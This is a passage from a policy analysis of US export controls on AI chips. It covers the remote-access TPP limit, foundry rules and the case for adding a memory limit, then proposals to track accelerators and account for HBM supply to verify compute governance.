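BIS also maintains that many of the older rental deals were already illegal. Since October 2023 exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS takes this to include a data centre where such a company uses more than half the computing power, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past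 deals contestable. The assertions don't quite contradict the opinions of 2009 and 2014, which were about selling access to a computer rather than shipping chips, but a company that had relied on those opinions could reasonably feel misled.

### What chip factories and packagers must do

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own designs manufactured abroad. Huawei had obtained its 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in breach of the controls, and a factory can't easily tell how fast a customer's chip will be once somebody has packaged it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore told manufacturers to presume that any logic chip made with a 16 nm or newer process is a controlled data-centre chip. There were three ways to overcome the presumption:

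- The designer is on BIS's approved list, which began with 33 companies including Nvidia, AMD and Alphabet, or has temporary "authorized" status.
- The manufacturer packages the chip itself outside China and confirms that it is below a limit on transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the same thing.

The limit is 30 billion transistors per package. For packages without HBM, it is 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The manufacturer estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the transistor density of the process. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, for example, 30 billion transistors would take up 300 square millimetres.

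The November rule removes the second and third options for designers with a location or parent company in China, in other countries that BIS considers risky, or in the five countries with the new licence requirement. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) advises manufacturers to recheck every design customer's location and parent company. If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the manufacturer now needs a licence to send a controlled chip anywhere. Only designers from Taiwan and certain allied countries can become authorized. Holland & Knight notes that this excludes Israeli designers, who face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

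The change closes a route for shell companies but also takes business from honest packagers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern in South Korea about Samsung's contract-manufacturing business and the country's packaging companies, which had used the faster procedure for designers from third countries.

### What 12 million TPP buys

BIS doesn't convert its limit into a number of chips, but National Law Review does. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the 758th H100 takes a data centre over the limit of 12,000,000. The same is true of the H200, which has the same processor. At March 2026 prices for one-year rentals, 758 H100s would cost about $16 million a year, a small contract for a company like ByteDance.

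The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 and never enforced, would have allowed exports of 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a licence. The new limit is less than half that and applies to everything a customer can use, not just one year's shipments.

The memory and bandwidth in this table come from the manufacturers' specifications:

| Accelerator | TPP each | Number that exceeds the limit | Total memory | Total memory bandwidth |
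|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 61 TB | 2,500 TB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 107 TB | 3,600 TB/s |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 147 TB | 3,400 TB/s |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 64 TB | 1,800 TB/s |

The H200s have 76% more memory than the H100s and 43% more bandwidth. The difference in useful output can be even larger. If every accelerator holds its own copy of the 70 GB model used as an example throughout, an H100 has room for seven short conversations and an H200 for 54. The formula for batches then gives a maximum of about 225,000 tokens a second for the 758 H100s and about 1.4 million for the 758 H200s.

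A sensible operator would narrow the gap by splitting each copy of the model across the eight accelerators in a server. Ignoring the time the accelerators spend exchanging results, the limits would be about 2.6 million tokens a second for the H200s and 1.7 million for the others. The H200s still produce 50% more text with the same TPP.

The B300s rank last on bandwidth because their high TPP reflects very fast 4-bit arithmetic. A Chinese company that mainly wants to run models, and has to stay below 12 million TPP, should therefore choose H200s or MI325Xs over B300s. Those accelerators use the most memory for their TPP, so the limit slightly increases demand for memory, the part in shortest supply. The effect is tiny for one data centre. The extra memory in 574 MI325Xs, compared with 758 H100s, would be enough for about 300 B300s.

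### Whether to add memory to the limit

BIS could require a licence above either 12 million TPP or a fixed amount of accelerator memory. If it chose 61 TB, roughly what the 758 H100s contain, the most that a data centre could provide without a licence would change as follows:

| Accelerator | Limit on TPP only | With a second limit of 61 TB |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 757 | 757 |
| H200 | 757 | 432 |
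| AMD MI325X | 573 | 238 |
| B300 | 222 | 211 |

Memory is also easier to check than speed. TPP depends on the manufacturer's performance claims, and BIS found that chip designers sometimes lie about performance. In its 2025 rule for manufacturers, BIS argued that controls work better when they depend on things a factory can verify. A packager knows how many HBM stacks it puts on a chip, and the higher transistor limit for packages without HBM already relies on this.

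The main argument for TPP alone is that exporters already calculate it for every product and have only one number to add up. But including memory takes little extra effort, because a data centre has to work out which chips each Chinese customer can use in any case, and then only needs to multiply the number of chips by the memory of each.

Evasion is a more serious problem, because a manufacturer can change an accelerator's memory more easily than its processor, for example by using 8-high stacks instead of 12-high ones. But a customer who rents accelerators with a third less memory does get less capacity, so this is closer to complying with the rule than to evading it.

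Deciding which memory to count is harder. A server also has ordinary DRAM next to its main processor, and an operator can move part of the key-value cache there. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted only HBM, it would miss this memory and the GDDR on graphics cards. If it counted all DRAM, cheap and slow memory would use up the allowance. Measuring bandwidth instead avoids much of this difficulty, since slow memory adds little to the total. BIS already put a ceiling on memory bandwidth in its January rule for H200 licences, so exporters know how to calculate it.

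Any fixed number will also become outdated. If compression shrinks the cache to a sixth of its size, 61 TB will serve many more people than it does now. TPP has a similar weakness, because better algorithms achieve more with the same amount of arithmetic.

Whether memory belongs in the limit depends on what BIS wants to prevent. Its stated aim is to keep Chinese companies from training and running advanced models, not to save memory for Americans. TPP is a reasonable measure for training but a poor one for running models. BIS could sensibly start by recording memory without limiting it. The monthly reports for the five countries already include each product's name and quantity, so BIS staff could look up each one's memory. If Chinese customers were choosing chips with a lot of memory, BIS would have a good case for adding a limit on bandwidth.

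### Laws that count training operations

Some laws measure how much arithmetic went into a model instead of how fast the hardware is. The total is

training operations = accelerators × top speed of each × share of that speed achieved × seconds

The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The November rule formally repeals it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks, and California's SB 53 of 2025 has a threshold of 10^26.

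These thresholds are far above what a data centre at BIS's limit could reach quickly. Running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Doing it in 90 days would take about 32,500 H100s. BIS's limit applies to much smaller customers, and also to those who only run models that somebody else has trained.

Memory doesn't affect the number of operations in a training run, so a run counts the same on H100s as on H200s, even if the H100's smaller memory makes it slower. But the shortage raises the price of those operations. At 40% of top speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which would have cost $119 million at the one-year rental price of October 2025 and $165 million at the March 2026 price. Somewhat fewer developers will cross the threshold as a result, whether or not their models are any safer.

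A government can check compliance with a training threshold only if it knows how the accelerators have been used. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes chips that log their own training activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more ambitious design, in which an extra processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors all the data going in and out of the accelerator and counts its operations. Such counters would have to be in the hardware before training starts. Counting the accelerators reveals less but doesn't require access to anyone's computations.

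### Tracking accelerators from the factory

BIS relies on suppliers to find out where their chips are and who is using them. Some proposals would have governments record every accelerator from the factory onward. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would combine sales records from chip designers and server makers with physical inspections. It argues that even secret government programmes will probably have bought their chips through channels that inspectors can trace.

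*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Six include tracking production, and seven include a registry of where the chips are. The paper divides the work into monitoring known accelerators, making sure that new ones go only to monitored places, and finding existing hidden ones.

Finding hidden accelerators is the hardest of these tasks. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A data centre at BIS's limit is about a thirteenth of that size. Ownership is also only partly known. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world had 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them, and attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

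New accelerators are much easier to follow because so few companies make the parts. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track each one through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation, and halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor. They consider only technical feasibility, not law, cost or national sovereignty. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* made a similar argument in 2023, when fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips at 14 nm or better.

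The United States already collects some of the necessary information. Chip manufacturers send BIS quarterly reports listing the model and quantity of the controlled chips they make for authorized designers. But they don't have to report on approved designers, which include Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Collecting reports on small, unfamiliar designers is a sensible way to catch shell companies, but it leaves BIS with almost no regular figures for the companies that design most of the world's accelerators.

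### Using memory as a check

Declared accelerator production can be checked against the supply of HBM, without following every chip. Dividing the number of available stacks by the number in each accelerator gives the maximum number of accelerators anyone could have built.

That limit depends heavily on the design. Epoch AI puts the HBM market in 2025 at $35 billion, which at its assumed price of $14 per gigabyte comes to 2.5 billion GB. If 95% of packages work, and all the memory went into one model, the most that companies could have built is:

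| Accelerator | HBM in each | Most accelerators | The same, in H100s of equal TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 30 million | 30 million |
| H200 | 144 GB | 16 million | 16 million |
| AMD MI325X | 256 GB | 9 million | 12 million |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 million | 28 million |

A ceiling somewhere between 8 million and 30 million isn't much use. It becomes useful once the designers declare how many of each model they have built, because an inspector can then add up the memory and compare it with what Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have shipped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares a chip registry to the way inspectors account for nuclear material, and the same method would work for HBM. With invented numbers, a year's accounts might look like this:

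| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Shipped by the manufacturers | 100 million |
| In declared, working accelerators | 92 million |
| In packages that failed | 5 million |
| Added to declared stocks | 2 million |
| **Unaccounted for** | **1 million** |

The missing 1% would be enough for 125,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. If they were B300s, that would be about 560 times as many as it takes to exceed BIS's new limit. Honest mistakes could easily be as large, and BIS allows the same 1% discrepancy for HBM sent to packaging plants in China. A memory count could therefore expose a large secret programme but not a small one. Inspectors could do better if every stack had a serial number and packagers recorded which accelerator it went into.

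### What the count would miss

Stockpiles are the most obvious gap. The 13 million stacks that Chinese companies obtained before and around the export deadline were enough for more than a million accelerators, and a count that began in 2025 would have missed most of those stacks. Stored memory is also very easy to hide, unlike data centres, which are large and hot. At the dimensions of Micron's HBM3E, a million bare stacks take up less than 90 litres, and all 13 million little more than a cubic metre. Inspectors would need an honest declaration of existing stocks at the start, and they would have few ways to check it.

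Shorter stacks would mislead inspectors only if they estimated the number of stacks from DRAM wafers instead of counting finished stacks. The same dies make 50% more 8-die stacks than 12-die stacks, so an estimate from wafers could be off by 50%. A designer could also put four stacks on each accelerator instead of eight and build twice as many accelerators. This would not increase the accelerators' total memory or the total size of the models they could hold, so inspectors should probably track gigabytes as well as stacks.

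A count of HBM leaves out accelerators that don't use it. Huawei's 950PR would probably be missing, as would the 3 million graphics cards that Chinese internet companies ordered and any chips that keep a model in SRAM. Inspectors could also count logic dies, but TSMC's advanced lines make processors for phones and PCs too, so inspectors would have to distinguish those from accelerator dies. HBM is convenient to count because it has almost no other use. If governments counted only HBM, designers who wanted to avoid attention would have a reason to use other memory, though their chips would be considerably slower.

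Secret production seems less likely than false accounting. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a hidden factory for advanced AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. A secret HBM line would face similar problems, since it needs DRAM wafers, equipment for through-silicon vias and a lot of practice, and even CXMT, which works openly, still has poor yields.

A declared factory could more easily produce more than it reports. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests watching a factory's purchases of materials, monitoring everything that leaves the site, and inspecting it for undeclared machines. It also warns that somebody could report chips as melted and keep them. In the invented accounts, failed packages contain 5 million stacks, five times the unexplained amount, so falsely reporting packages as scrap would be an attractive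 way to hide accelerators. Under the draft treaty, governments would buy broken AI chips cheaply and certify their destruction. Doing this for failed packages too would make the memory accounts much more reliable.

### Whether to start tracking during the shortage

Governments have reason to start tracking soon because production is still so concentrated and because tracking can't recover the history of chips that companies have already sold. If the world's compute triples every year, as Epoch AI projects, and tracking begins today, untracked accelerators will make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. If governments wait a year, the untracked share will fall just as quickly once tracking starts, but three times as much compute will be permanently outside the records.

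The shortage makes memory easier to track in some ways. Manufacturers hold little unsold memory, so fewer stacks can go missing from their stock. They have long-term contracts with most of their large customers, so they know who those customers are. They can also turn away a buyer who won't answer questions, because another is waiting. In a glut, they might be less selective. Keeping records would cost them little compared with their current profits.

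High prices also make smuggling more profitable. At grey-market prices in China, a smuggler can now earn up to $600,000 more on a server with eight H200s than a year earlier. Some of that money can pay for false papers, shell companies and bribes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes research that uses customs data to spot unusual flows of chips through intermediary countries. This method might catch large-scale smuggling but would probably miss servers smuggled a few at a time.

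The shortage is also funding new suppliers, especially CXMT. A count of memory that covered only Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would miss very little today. By 2028, it could miss an amount equal to about 9% of Nvidia's memory, enough for a very large AI programme, if Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei is right.

Whether suppliers take part matters more than how many there are. Inspecting four large HBM manufacturers, including CXMT, would be hardly more difficult than inspecting three. But without China's agreement, inspectors would have no access to CXMT's factories, even if CXMT remained the only Chinese producer. The United States and its allies could start counting their own production now, and the records would be useful in later negotiations. China, however, has little reason to open its factories while American policy is to keep it short of HBM.

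Koopmanschap and Barten also worry that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, so that smaller data centres, which are harder to find, would be enough. They expect tracking new chips to remain feasible but finding hidden ones to become impossible. On that view, starting early is valuable mainly because it leaves fewer accelerators for inspectors to search for later.
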